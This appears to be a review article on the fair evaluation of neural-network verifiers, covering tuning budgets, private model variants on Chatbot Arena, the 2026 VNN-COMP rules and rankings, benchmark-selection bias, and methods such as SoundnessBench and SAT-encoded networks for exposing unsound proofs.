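*Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) recommends giving every method the same tuning budget. If the team also tries 20 settings for the rival, the expected difference between the tools falls to zero. But if the variation is luck on particular instances, both reported scores are still 3.7 points too high, and the team must retest the chosen settings on new instances to learn how well the tools perform.

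If some settings really suit the problems better, the tuned score is accurate and a retest will confirm it. The comparison is then unfair only because the rival had no chance to improve. Giving both methods an equal tuning budget corrects this, but developers still have an advantage from the many decisions they made about their own tool before the final comparison.

### Private variants on a leaderboard

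Readers of a paper rarely know how many variants its authors tried. Singh, Nan and colleagues obtained unusual evidence on this from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models. Visitors enter a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into a score for each language model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many variants privately and published a score for only the one they released. Between January and March 2025, they identified 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which Meta tested shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Another 16 on the site's image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. The conference version adds that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

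To measure the possible benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The team also ran a simulation, but the paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

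The website's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that any company could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that large companies submitted more because they developed more. They estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes arrive. They pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped.

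The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the simulation mixed two effects. A company may choose a variant that is better, which the note considers a proper use of a benchmark, or one that was lucky. Only luck makes the chosen variant's score too high.

The operators are right about this distinction, and the identical copies are weak evidence of a large effect. The copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If these were 95 per cent intervals, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But overlapping margins do not remove the advantage, because a company that can discard the lower score benefits from this noise. At this noise level, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high on average. The operators' lower estimate is plausible for models with more votes.

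New votes correct a lucky score, but a company that tests 27 variants still has an advantage over a company that tests one. It can release the variant that visitors to this website like best, even if that variant is no better at other tasks. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories.

Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Several members of Singh's team worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the operators were defending their own product. LMArena's September 2025 policy still allows companies to test several variants privately, but it marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive (LMArena, 2025).

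### How verifier papers set up their rivals

Developers of verifiers have tried several ways of treating rivals fairly. *PEREGRiNN* (2020), which introduces a verifier of that name, ran every tool on a single processor core. This gave every tool the same computing power, but it slows tools designed to use many cores the most. The developers otherwise left Marabou and Neurify on their default settings, but they switched off nnenum's search for counterexamples. The effect of that change is harder to judge, because the search is a useful feature but only wastes time on properties that hold.

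In *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, NeuralSAT's developers ran the other verifiers with scripts that those tools' own developers had written for the 2022 competition and tailored to each benchmark. All the tools ran on the same machine, three times per instance, with time limits long enough for the rivals to perform about as well as they had in the competition. NeuralSAT came second, solving 547 of 683 instances, behind α,β-CROWN with 585.

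This largely removes the suspicion that the NeuralSAT team ran rival tools badly, at least on the four competition benchmarks. The scripts could not have been tailored to the fifth benchmark because the team created it, discarding problems that α,β-CROWN or another rival, MN-BaB, solved within 20 seconds. Even so, α,β-CROWN solved all 60 remaining problems and NeuralSAT solved 58.

The NeuralSAT team also reports that α,β-CROWN's developers had adjusted ten settings per benchmark on average, whereas NeuralSAT used the same settings throughout. The team suggests that NeuralSAT may therefore perform better on new problems. This is possible, but a tool with fixed settings may still have been tuned. NeuralSAT restarts its search up to three times, after 300 branches or 50 seconds, and its developers had to choose those numbers.

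Borrowed scripts cannot help when a rival tool is unavailable. VeriNet came second in the 2021 competition and third in 2022, but the team could not obtain the commercial licence it required, so they used nnenum instead. Weber and colleagues advise researchers to use the latest version of every method, but the latest version is not always the strongest. The 2022 version of Marabou solved 142 ACAS Xu instances, while the 2021 version solved 184. The NeuralSAT developers included both, so readers could see the stronger result.

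In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) compared a new verifier in their CORA software with five leading tools. Instead of running those tools themselves, they used published scores from the 2024 competition, where each tool's developers had chosen its settings. CORA ran on a laptop whose graphics processor had 8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 24 on the competition's servers, so better hardware could not explain its success. It matched the best score on four of eight benchmarks.

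This design protects the rivals from poor settings, but it makes CORA's losses hard to interpret. On a benchmark of networks that classify sentences, CORA solved 89.2 per cent of the instances and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. The difference could come from the algorithm, the laptop or both. The published scores also leave out any improvements to the rivals since 2024. Koller and colleagues chose the eight benchmarks after the problems and the rivals' results were public.

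Running times from different computers are a poor basis for comparison even when the hardware looks the same. In *AutoTuneBench*, one change to a program made it 17.4 per cent faster on one machine and 0.5 per cent faster on another of the same model. Counting solved instances reduces this problem, because the computer's speed then affects the result only for instances whose running time is close to the limit.

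Larger differences in hardware can still change how the tools rank. When Koller and colleagues ran CORA on the laptop's ordinary processor, it solved 95.7 per cent of the ACAS Xu instances, fewer than any of the five rivals. With the graphics processor, which handled many parts of a problem at once, the same algorithm solved 99.5 per cent and tied for second place.

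## How far do verification competitions remove the authors' advantage?

In a competition, no single team picks the problems, sets up its rivals' tools and chooses the metric. The main example for neural networks is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run every year since 2020. The teams still make many of the decisions, but they do so jointly and before they know the final results.

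### The 2026 edition step by step

The organisers settled the rules in May 2026, after a public discussion that began in March. Researchers proposed benchmarks between April and June. Each proposer supplied the networks and properties and set a time limit for every instance, normally totalling no more than six hours per benchmark.

The teams that had entered tools then voted on the benchmarks. A benchmark went into the regular track, which decides the main ranking, if at least half of the participants voted for it. One vote was enough for the extended track, which has its own ranking. The regular track ended up with 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances, and the extended track with six benchmarks and 245 instances.

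Each team chose one of three types of rented Amazon server that cost about the same. One had 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor, and the other two had fewer cores and a graphics processor. Ten of the 13 tools used the same type of server, one with a graphics processor. By mid-July the teams had submitted their tools, their chosen settings, and scripts to install and run the tools. The organisers ran everything.

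A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, and lost 150 for each wrong one. It got nothing if it ran out of time or could not decide. Speed brought no extra points. The organisers then scaled the points on each benchmark:

benchmark score = 100 × the tool's points / the most points any tool earned

A tool with negative points scored zero. On the cersyve benchmark, for example, three tools solved all 12 instances and earned 120 points each, for a score of 100. PyRAT solved 11 and scored 91.7. nnenum solved three but received one penalty, so it had 30 − 150 = −120 points and scored zero.

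The final score was the sum of the scaled scores on the 24 benchmarks, so the maximum was 2,400. The scaling means that a large benchmark counts no more than a small one. Without it, safeNLP, a benchmark of networks that classify sentences, would have accounted for almost a third of the result, because it has 1,080 of the 3,373 instances. The drawback is that a single instance of cersyve is worth 90 times as much as one of safeNLP.

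### The 2026 results

Ladner and colleagues report these results for the regular track:

| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 |
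| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 |

The two leaders, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, tied on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN did better on nine and Vibecheck on two. More than half of the final gap of 65.4 points came from one benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, on which α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22.

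Vibecheck was a new tool that a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It combines several known techniques with a program for splitting problems on a graphics processor that its developers think may be new. One of the known techniques tightens output ranges in the style of α-CROWN, one of the methods behind α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck received no penalties in the regular track.

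A coding agent can repeatedly run a tool on public benchmarks and revise it after each run, so Vibecheck might fit the competition's familiar problems unusually closely. The extended track gives a limited test of this, because four of its benchmarks were new in 2026. Vibecheck scored 76 on one of them and between 98 and 100 on the other three. But its developers had several weeks to study these benchmarks before submitting the tool.

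The large penalty affected third place. NeuralSAT solved 963 safeNLP instances but received 86 penalties, so it scored zero on that benchmark. If it had given no answer on those 86 instances, it would have scored 89.2 there and finished about one point ahead of PyRAT.

### Advantages that the rules remove

The strongest protection competitions offer is that each tool's own developers choose its settings and server, so a weak result is much less likely to come from a rival running the tool carelessly.

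Developers also cannot drop the benchmarks on which their tool does badly, since a tool scores zero on any benchmark it skips. They cannot change the metric after seeing the results. The published tables include Agate's total score of zero, a result few developers would put in a paper of their own. Its developer attributes the score partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

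*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams submitted tools to the previous year's competition but one withdrew during the evaluation. Whatever that team's reason was, developers who can withdraw at this stage can still keep a bad score out of the tables. Developers can also choose not to enter, so winning shows only that a tool beat the others entered.

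### Competitors as organisers and proposers

VNN-COMP is not neutral in the sense of Boulesteix and colleagues, because many of its organisers have a stake in the outcome. Seven of the 11 people on its organising committee belonged to a team with a tool in the 2026 regular track, including both general chairs and three of the four evaluation chairs. Nobody on the 2026 α,β-CROWN team was on the committee, although the fourth evaluation chair had co-written a paper on one of the methods that α,β-CROWN uses.

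The organisers have limited their ability to favour their own tools. An automatic system runs every tool in the same way, and the result files and scoring scripts are public. In 2026 the organisers also published the evaluation system, so outsiders can rerun the tests. An organiser could favour a tool only through the rules or the choice of benchmarks, where others could see it.

The choice of benchmarks leaves more room for bias. People with a tool in the contest proposed at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven. Stanley Bak, who worked on both Vibecheck and nnenum, proposed three, two of them with colleagues. The CORA team, a member of the NeuralSAT team and the developer of SuperSimple each proposed one. The same people then voted on which benchmarks would count.

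An earlier edition shows how much a benchmark can favour one tool. James Ferlez proposed a benchmark of two-level lattice networks, which have a special structure, to compare general verifiers with algorithms written for that structure. He had co-written one such algorithm, FastBATLLNN. In five of the instances listed in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), FastBATLLNN took between 0.02 and 0.22 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took between 6 and 25. Ferlez stated his purpose openly, and the comparison was reasonable, but the benchmark gave one tool a large speed advantage when the competition still awarded points for speed.

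### Do teams do better on their own benchmarks?

The 2026 tables allow a small descriptive check of whether teams did better on the benchmarks they had proposed. The table below gives each tool's average place among the 13 tools. Tied tools share the better place, and tools without points on a benchmark tie for the place behind those that scored. Vibecheck and nnenum have the same three benchmarks because Bak worked on both tools.

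| Tool | Benchmarks its team proposed | Average place on these | Average place on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Vibecheck | 3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| CORA | 1 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| SuperSimple | 1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| nnenum | 3 | 4.7 | 8.3 |

Four tools placed better on their own team's benchmarks and two placed worse, so there is no clear home advantage. Three of the six rows depend on a single benchmark, and nnenum's average includes a benchmark where it scored no points and still tied for fifth, because only four tools scored. With so few results, a modest advantage could easily go undetected.

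α,β-CROWN came first or joint first on all 17 benchmarks that other people had proposed. All the points it lost in the regular track, it lost on its own team's benchmarks. One wrong answer cost it first place on SoundnessBench, which its developers had created to catch unsound verifiers. On a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, it lost to ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The scoring rules accept a reported proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

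On the seven benchmarks that α,β-CROWN's developers proposed, Vibecheck scored a total of 646.1 points and α,β-CROWN scored 643.9. α,β-CROWN's overall lead therefore came entirely from the other benchmarks.

Rankings can hide a home advantage for a tool that wins almost everywhere, so the size of its lead is also worth checking. α,β-CROWN led PyRAT by an average of 38 points on the seven benchmarks that the α,β-CROWN team proposed and by 16 on the others. This difference is not good evidence of a home advantage, because Vibecheck, whose developers had no part in proposing those seven benchmarks, led PyRAT by 38 points on them and by 12 on the rest.

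The scores are consistent with either of two explanations. The seven benchmarks may be harder, which separates strong tools from weaker ones, or they may favour techniques that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck share. Researchers tend to propose problems that their kind of method can nearly solve, and this would help every tool of that kind, including a rival's.

The benchmarks that competitors proposed had little effect on who finished at the top in 2026 and more on the order in the middle. Removing the seven α,β-CROWN benchmarks from the total leaves the first four places unchanged. Removing all 13 of the competitors' benchmarks leaves the first three unchanged but moves CORA from sixth to fourth.

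### The effect of the vote

The vote mattered more for first place. All 16 benchmarks from the 2025 regular track returned in 2026, some in revised form. Seven more moved up from the extended track, and one was new. α,β-CROWN won with these eight additions, but on the 16 returning benchmarks alone, Vibecheck would have beaten it by 1592.3 points to 1582.4.

This is not evidence that anyone voted strategically. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed three of the eight benchmarks, and these contributed only nine points to its lead over Vibecheck. The traffic-sign benchmark contributed 38.9 points, and its proposers had no tool in the contest. Another 11.1 points came from VGGNet-16, a benchmark Bak had proposed that uses a large image classifier. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances, and Bak's Vibecheck solved 16.

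α,β-CROWN would also have won on the 16 older benchmarks if it had left unanswered the one SoundnessBench instance it got wrong. The two tools were so close that the choice of benchmarks or one penalty could change the winner. Neither could have brought PyRAT, which was more than 450 points behind, close to winning.

The benchmarks were public before the vote, so a team could try its tool on them and get some idea of which would suit it. But it could not know how its rivals' final versions would perform, and it had only one vote among many. A developer who picks benchmarks for a paper can run all the tools first and needs nobody's agreement.

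### A benchmark sampled by one tool's running times

Konstantin Kaulen, who developed SuperSimple, proposed a benchmark of image classifiers that their developers had trained to be robust. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per instance. It failed to finish in time on 2,994 of the 60,000 instances, or 5 per cent. For each network, he then chose ten instances according to its running time:

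| Running time of α,β-CROWN | Instances per network | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |
| Not finished after 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |

The sampling probably put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, even though the benchmark was built with it. Instances that α,β-CROWN could not finish make up 18 of the benchmark's 60 (30 per cent) but only 5 per cent of the original 60,000, so a random sample of 60 would have contained about three. A rival with different strengths could have solved many of the 18.

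α,β-CROWN still came first, with 38 of the 60 instances. Vibecheck solved 33 and NeuralSAT 20. The average time limit in the competition was 360 seconds, so α,β-CROWN could not be expected to repeat every success it had achieved in 1,000. The ranking on this benchmark is therefore reasonably good evidence for α,β-CROWN, but the scores understate how well it handles typical images on these networks.

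The α,β-CROWN team filtered three of its own benchmarks in a similar way. For the vision transformers and two sets of image classifiers, it removed the instances that a simple version of CROWN, the method its tool builds on, could prove. This makes the benchmarks harder for the team's own approach and avoids wasting time on easy problems. But the team judged what was easy using only one family of methods, so instances that are trivial for a different technique may remain.

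### SuperSimple and the easy instances

Even after such filtering, a large share of the competition's instances are easy. Kaulen wrote SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier, to measure that share. It first runs a standard search for a counterexample, repeatedly changing the input in the direction most likely to break the property. If this fails, it computes ranges for the network's outputs with CROWN and then with α-CROWN. If the ranges are not tight enough for a proof, it stops without an answer. It never uses the leading tools' main technique, splitting a problem into smaller parts.

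SuperSimple ran on the server without a graphics processor and came ninth, with 665.3 points. It solved 1,551 instances, or 46 per cent of the regular track. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007) but only 27 per cent as many proofs (544). Most of the difference between a basic verifier and the best one is therefore in how many properties they can prove.

The easy instances are concentrated in a few benchmarks. More than half of the instances SuperSimple solved came from safeNLP, where it found all 662 counterexamples that the leading tools found. It also solved 149 of 150 instances on a benchmark of malware classifiers, one more than Vibecheck, and 147 of 180 on the CORA team's benchmark, where the best tools solved 152. These last two benchmarks barely distinguish a sophisticated verifier from a simple one, but because every benchmark has equal weight, they still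 supplied up to 200 of the 2,400 points.

SuperSimple proved nothing on the three benchmarks that the α,β-CROWN team had filtered. This was expected, because the filter had removed what plain CROWN could prove, and the slightly stronger α-CROWN evidently could not prove the rest.

SuperSimple is also useful outside the competition, as a baseline for published results. It solves 76 per cent of safeNLP, so if developers reported that their new verifier solved 80 per cent, including the SuperSimple result would show readers how much the new method adds. However, SuperSimple relies on software from the α,β-CROWN developers, so it measures what is easy for that family of methods. It also received 14 penalties on one benchmark, so even a simple baseline needs checking.

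### Changes to the rules since 2020

The organisers introduced most of the protections gradually. In 2021 they began to use common file formats and run all the tools themselves on rented servers. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* reports that twelve teams took part that year and supplied their own settings. In 2022 the organisers added a standard format for counterexamples and required scripts that install each tool automatically. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* reports that networks and properties became larger and more complex every year, and that some benchmarks came from industry.

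The organisers increased the penalty for wrong answers after 2022, divided the benchmarks into regular and extended tracks in 2024, and abolished the bonus for fast answers in 2025. Developers therefore no longer gain by saving a second on an instance they can already solve. The time limit still matters, and the benchmark's proposer sets it. The CORA team gave its benchmark short limits, averaging 30 seconds per instance, to encourage fast verification, and its own tool came eighth on that benchmark.

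In 2025 the organisers decided how strictly to check counterexamples after they had found a problem with the results. Some counterexamples violated the property on one computer but not on another because of tiny rounding differences. Under an exact check, NNV came fifth with 796.4 points and nnenum sixth with 740.3. With a tolerance of one millionth, the two swapped places, with nnenum on 740.8 and NNV on 697.3. Both teams included an organiser. Kaulen and colleagues based the official places on the exact check but published both rankings, so readers can see how much the decision mattered. In 2026 the organisers wrote a detailed rule for such cases.

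### Hidden instances and remaining tuning

If developers know every instance in advance, they can adjust their tools to solve each one. VNN-COMP therefore asks benchmark proposers for a program that generates instances from a random seed, a number that determines, for example, which images the program picks. The organisers can use a new seed after the teams have fixed their settings. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) and *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) both state that participants chose their settings before the final test sets became public. Kaulen and colleagues say the same of the 2025 competition.

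A new seed prevents developers from tuning to particular images, but the networks usually stay the same, so a team can still learn which settings work best for a given classifier and use them on any image. Some benchmarks have nothing to redraw. ACAS Xu, for example, has the same 186 instances every year. In 2026, three tools solved all of them and seven solved more than 95 per cent, not counting tools that lost points through penalties.

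The teams use this freedom to different degrees. NNV's developers say they tailor their approach to each benchmark. Agate's developer changed only the amount of work sent to the graphics processor at once, and only for large networks. NeuralSAT's developers again report no tuning. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate competition version and asks people to use the main version for anything except reproducing the results.

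Letting every team tune its own tool is fair to the competitors, but it limits what the ranking means for everyone else. An engineer with a new network has no tuned settings for it, so König and colleagues' tests on default settings are closer to the results that engineer would get. The organisers know about the problem. Kaulen and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future competitions, and Ladner and colleagues repeat the idea a year later.

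A more demanding test would use networks that no team has seen, so the organisers would have to keep whole benchmarks secret until the tools were final. More tools would then fail on networks they do not support, as they did in König and colleagues' comparison. Hidden instances of known networks are a compromise between testing tools on unseen material and avoiding these failures.

### A competition without a ranking

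ARCH-COMP, a "friendly competition" attached to a workshop on verifying systems that change over time, deals with the authors' advantage differently. One of its categories covers neural networks that control a physical system. In its cruise-control benchmark, a network sets a car's acceleration every tenth of a second while the car in front slows down, and the tools must show that the distance between the cars stays safe for five seconds. The network runs 50 times, and each output affects its next input, whereas VNN-COMP mostly checks a single calculation by a network.

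*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers five tools tested on 12 benchmarks. Each of the 11 people who wrote it had developed one of the tools. They chose the benchmarks in an online forum that anyone can join, reused the previous year's set, ran all the tools on the same hardware and published the code.

Some competition reports do not rank the tools. Their stated aim is to show what current tools can do, and they note that agreeing on the benchmarks required compromises, so "some tools may benefit more from the presented choice than others". VNN-COMP's benchmarks also come from an agreement among competitors, so it has the same weakness, but readers can forget this more easily because its scores appear in a single table.

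Without a ranking, developers have less reason to argue over the benchmarks, but they can still quote the most favourable running times in later papers, and readers have to work out which results are comparable. In 2025 a newcomer, immrax, modelled the network controller as adjusting its output continuously, while the other four tools modelled it as updating at fixed intervals. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute differing results on two benchmarks to this difference. In a ranking, the organisers would have had to decide whether immrax had solved the same problem as the other tools.

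## How can a verifier be checked when nobody knows the right answer?

When a verifier reports that a property fails, it also supplies an input that violates the property, so anyone can check the report by running the network on that input. A report that the property holds usually comes with nothing to check. Refuting it requires a counterexample that the verifier missed, and on a hard instance nobody may be able to find one.

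An unsound verifier can therefore profit from guessing. Suppose a tool in VNN-COMP answers "holds" whenever it cannot decide, and let p be the chance that another tool produces a valid counterexample. With 10 points for a correct answer and a penalty of 150 for a wrong one, the average gain from such a guess is

10(1 − p) − 150p = 10 − 160p

which is positive if p is below 1/16, or about 6 per cent. If a benchmark's proposers have already removed the instances with easy counterexamples, p may be close to zero.

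SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, guessed in roughly this way. It samples many inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs and can report "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". According to Ladner and colleagues, SobolBox received credit for 204 of them in the regular track and only two penalties. On a benchmark of image generators, it received credit for nine "holds" answers, while no other tool received credit for more than eight.

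People can check a verifier's "fails" answers but not most of its "holds" answers, so false proofs stay hidden. This resembles verification bias in medicine, where doctors give the reference test mainly to patients with a positive result and so miss cases among the rest. The causes differ, however, because the gap in medicine comes from doctors' decisions about whom to test, while the gap in verification comes from the difficulty of the problem.

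### Perfect scores on one benchmark

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recall in *SoundnessBench* that a verifier called Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark in a 2023 competition. These proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. The competition's usual check could not expose the error because no other entrant had found a counterexample.

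No tool found a counterexample to ACT's 200 reported proofs in 2026, so they also went unchallenged. Ladner and colleagues do not call ACT's result wrong, and its method may simply suit these networks. ACT also includes an error check that compares sampled outputs with its computed ranges. However, on another benchmark of image classifiers, ACT proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. At least 77 of ACT's transformer proofs have no support from α,β-CROWN and need a separate check before anyone relies on them.

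The α,β-CROWN team removed most instances with counterexamples from the benchmark, and it warns in its own description that the remaining ones may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues count 1,135 incorrect answers in the regular track:

| Tool | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
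| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Agate accounts for 84 per cent of the total, and most of its errors probably came from the late bug in its code for writing out counterexamples. On safeNLP, the leading tools found 662 counterexamples and Agate received 661 penalties. On ACAS Xu, the numbers were 47 and 46. Agate had probably found nearly all of these counterexamples but written them out in the wrong format.

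The bug does not explain all of Agate's penalties. On a power-grid benchmark with 69 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 62 properties and found six counterexamples, so at most seven properties could fail. Agate received 15 penalties there. At least eight of them must have been for reporting that a property fails when it holds, unless α,β-CROWN's proofs are wrong.

Of the 180 errors by other tools, 140 came from NeuralSAT and nnenum on safeNLP. The published count does not separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples, although false proofs are far more dangerous for users.

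### Counterexamples close to the boundary

The rounding differences that complicated the 2025 results can make even a counterexample hard to judge. One remedy is to allow a fixed tolerance, but Ladner and colleagues object that this changes the problem, because one verifier could correctly prove the original property while another submits a counterexample valid only for the loosened version.

In 2026 the organisers ignored the outputs that tools reported and ran each submitted input through one fixed version of standard software. The input had to lie exactly within the permitted range. The score then depended on the output:

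| Output in the organisers' software | Points for the tool that reported the failure | Consequence for tools that reported "holds" |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the property exactly | +10 | −150 |
| Comes within 0.0001 of breaking it | +10 | None |
| Does neither | −150 | None |

Suppose a score must stay above zero. A tool finds an input for which it computes −0.00002, but the organisers' software computes +0.00003. The tool gets 10 points, and so does any tool that reported "holds". Contradictory answers can therefore both earn full marks, but only in borderline cases. This is a sensible compromise for scoring, because neither tool loses points over a rounding difference, but it doesn't settle which answer is correct. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that other software might classify the same input differently.

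### Hiding counterexamples in a network

People who build a benchmark can expose a false proof without another tool if they know the right answers in advance. Zhou and colleagues made this possible by training networks that contain counterexamples only they know about.

They built 26 small networks, each with 20 random inputs and random labels. Near ten of the inputs they planted a counterexample, a point where the network should give the wrong label. They planted none near the other ten, so that developers could not assume every property was false. They then trained each network to be wrong at the planted points but right at every other nearby point that an attack program tried. Because these goals conflicted, they aimed for only a narrow error at the planted points. They also trained on attacks from the latest 300 rounds, because training on the newest attack alone tended to undo earlier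 progress.

Finally, they searched for the planted points with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with a second suite of attacks. They discarded any counterexample these searches found, which left 206 of the original 260. The remaining counterexamples are hard to find because they occupy tiny regions. On one network with ε = 0.5, the planted points were on average less than 0.0003 away from an input with the right label.

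Hiding them matters because many verifiers begin with a quick search for counterexamples. If the search succeeds, the verifier never runs the code that constructs proofs, and errors in that code go unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers for up to 100 seconds per instance and found false proofs from three of them:

| Verifier | Networks with false proofs |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Two with average pooling |
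| NeuralSAT | The same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | One with tanh and two vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | None, but it does not support the transformers |
| PyRAT | None, but it does not support the transformers |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. An average-pooling layer replaces each small patch of values with its average, then moves along to the next patch. Both verifiers used a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the patch always moves by its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library silently computed wrong ranges. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspected a fault in its interaction with an external solver but had not found the exact cause.

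Checking verifiers against each other can miss errors when they share a library, as these two tools did. If both had reported "holds" in a competition, their agreement would have looked like confirmation, even though both results came from the same mistake.

Passing SoundnessBench is weaker evidence than failing it, because a verifier that runs out of time also produces no false proofs. On the networks with two convolutional layers, PyRAT proved only 12.5 per cent of the properties without planted counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN proved 32.5 per cent with one of its two search strategies. PyRAT may therefore have produced no false proofs partly because it rarely reached an answer.

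### Does it matter who built SoundnessBench?

Huan Zhang, one of SoundnessBench's creators, is the faculty adviser of the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the version of the benchmark used in VNN-COMP. This conflict of interest does little harm when the benchmark is used to catch false proofs. Anyone can run a planted counterexample, so the creators cannot invent a fault in a rival's tool. They also publicly reported a serious bug in α,β-CROWN itself. They could still favour their tool by leaving out kinds of network on which they suspect it is unsound, which is a good reason to use tests from other teams as well.

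The conflict matters more when tools earn points for finding the hidden counterexamples. In the original design, every coordinate of a planted point is within 0.02ε of the edge of its permitted range, so a developer who knows this can concentrate the search near the corners. That information is public, but the creators had it first. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples on the version made by its own team, while Vibecheck found 39 and NeuralSAT 13. α,β-CROWN also found the most counterexamples overall, so its lead here is not evidence that its developers used inside knowledge.

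The competition made little use of the known answers. A tool lost points for a false proof only if some tool found the counterexample, and Ladner and colleagues list scoring against known answers as an idea for the future.

### Turning logic puzzles into networks

For the SAT ReLU benchmark, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester instead started from logical formulas whose answers are already known and encoded each one as a network. A formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and it is satisfiable if some choice of true and false values makes every clause true.

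The encoding can work as follows. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The example clause is false only if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and the neuron

ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. If the network starts from 1 and subtracts one such neuron for each clause, its output reaches 1 only when every clause is true. Inputs between 0 and 1 would spoil this, so the network needs a second output that detects them. For each input x, the expression

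ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The property to verify is that no input brings the first output to 1 while keeping the second at 0. It holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

Manino's benchmark has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, so it can expose both false proofs and false reports of failure. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright were correct on all 100. Agate received 42 penalties, SuperSimple 14 and CORA one.

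Despite its perfect result, NeuralSAT received most of its penalties on safeNLP and eight on SoundnessBench. The SAT ReLU networks have a single hidden layer and no pooling or convolution, so a tool can pass this test and still have bugs in the code for other layers.

### Networks built to be robust

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* describes VeriStress-GT, a program that builds networks for which the property being verified holds by design. One of its nine constructions uses pairs of neurons that add different constants to the same signal s. If one neuron computes ReLU(s + 0.1) and the other ReLU(s − 0.1), the first output minus the second is never negative. The network adds many such differences to the score of the correct label, so that label always scores highest.

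The proof is easy for a person but can be hard for a verifier. If s lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.1 and the second's between 0 and 0.9. A verifier that treats the neurons separately can prove only that the difference is at least −0.9, although the true difference is never below 0. With many pairs, the lost precision adds up.

The researchers tested five verifiers on 225 instances, with a limit of 600 seconds each:

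| Verifier | Correct proofs | False reports of failure | No answer or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 35 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 65 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 98 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 122 |

Only eight of the 773 definite answers were wrong. The researchers attribute many of the errors to numerical tolerances. For some instances, they had computed the exact distance to the nearest counterexample and set ε to 99.9 per cent of it, so a small rounding error could produce a false report.

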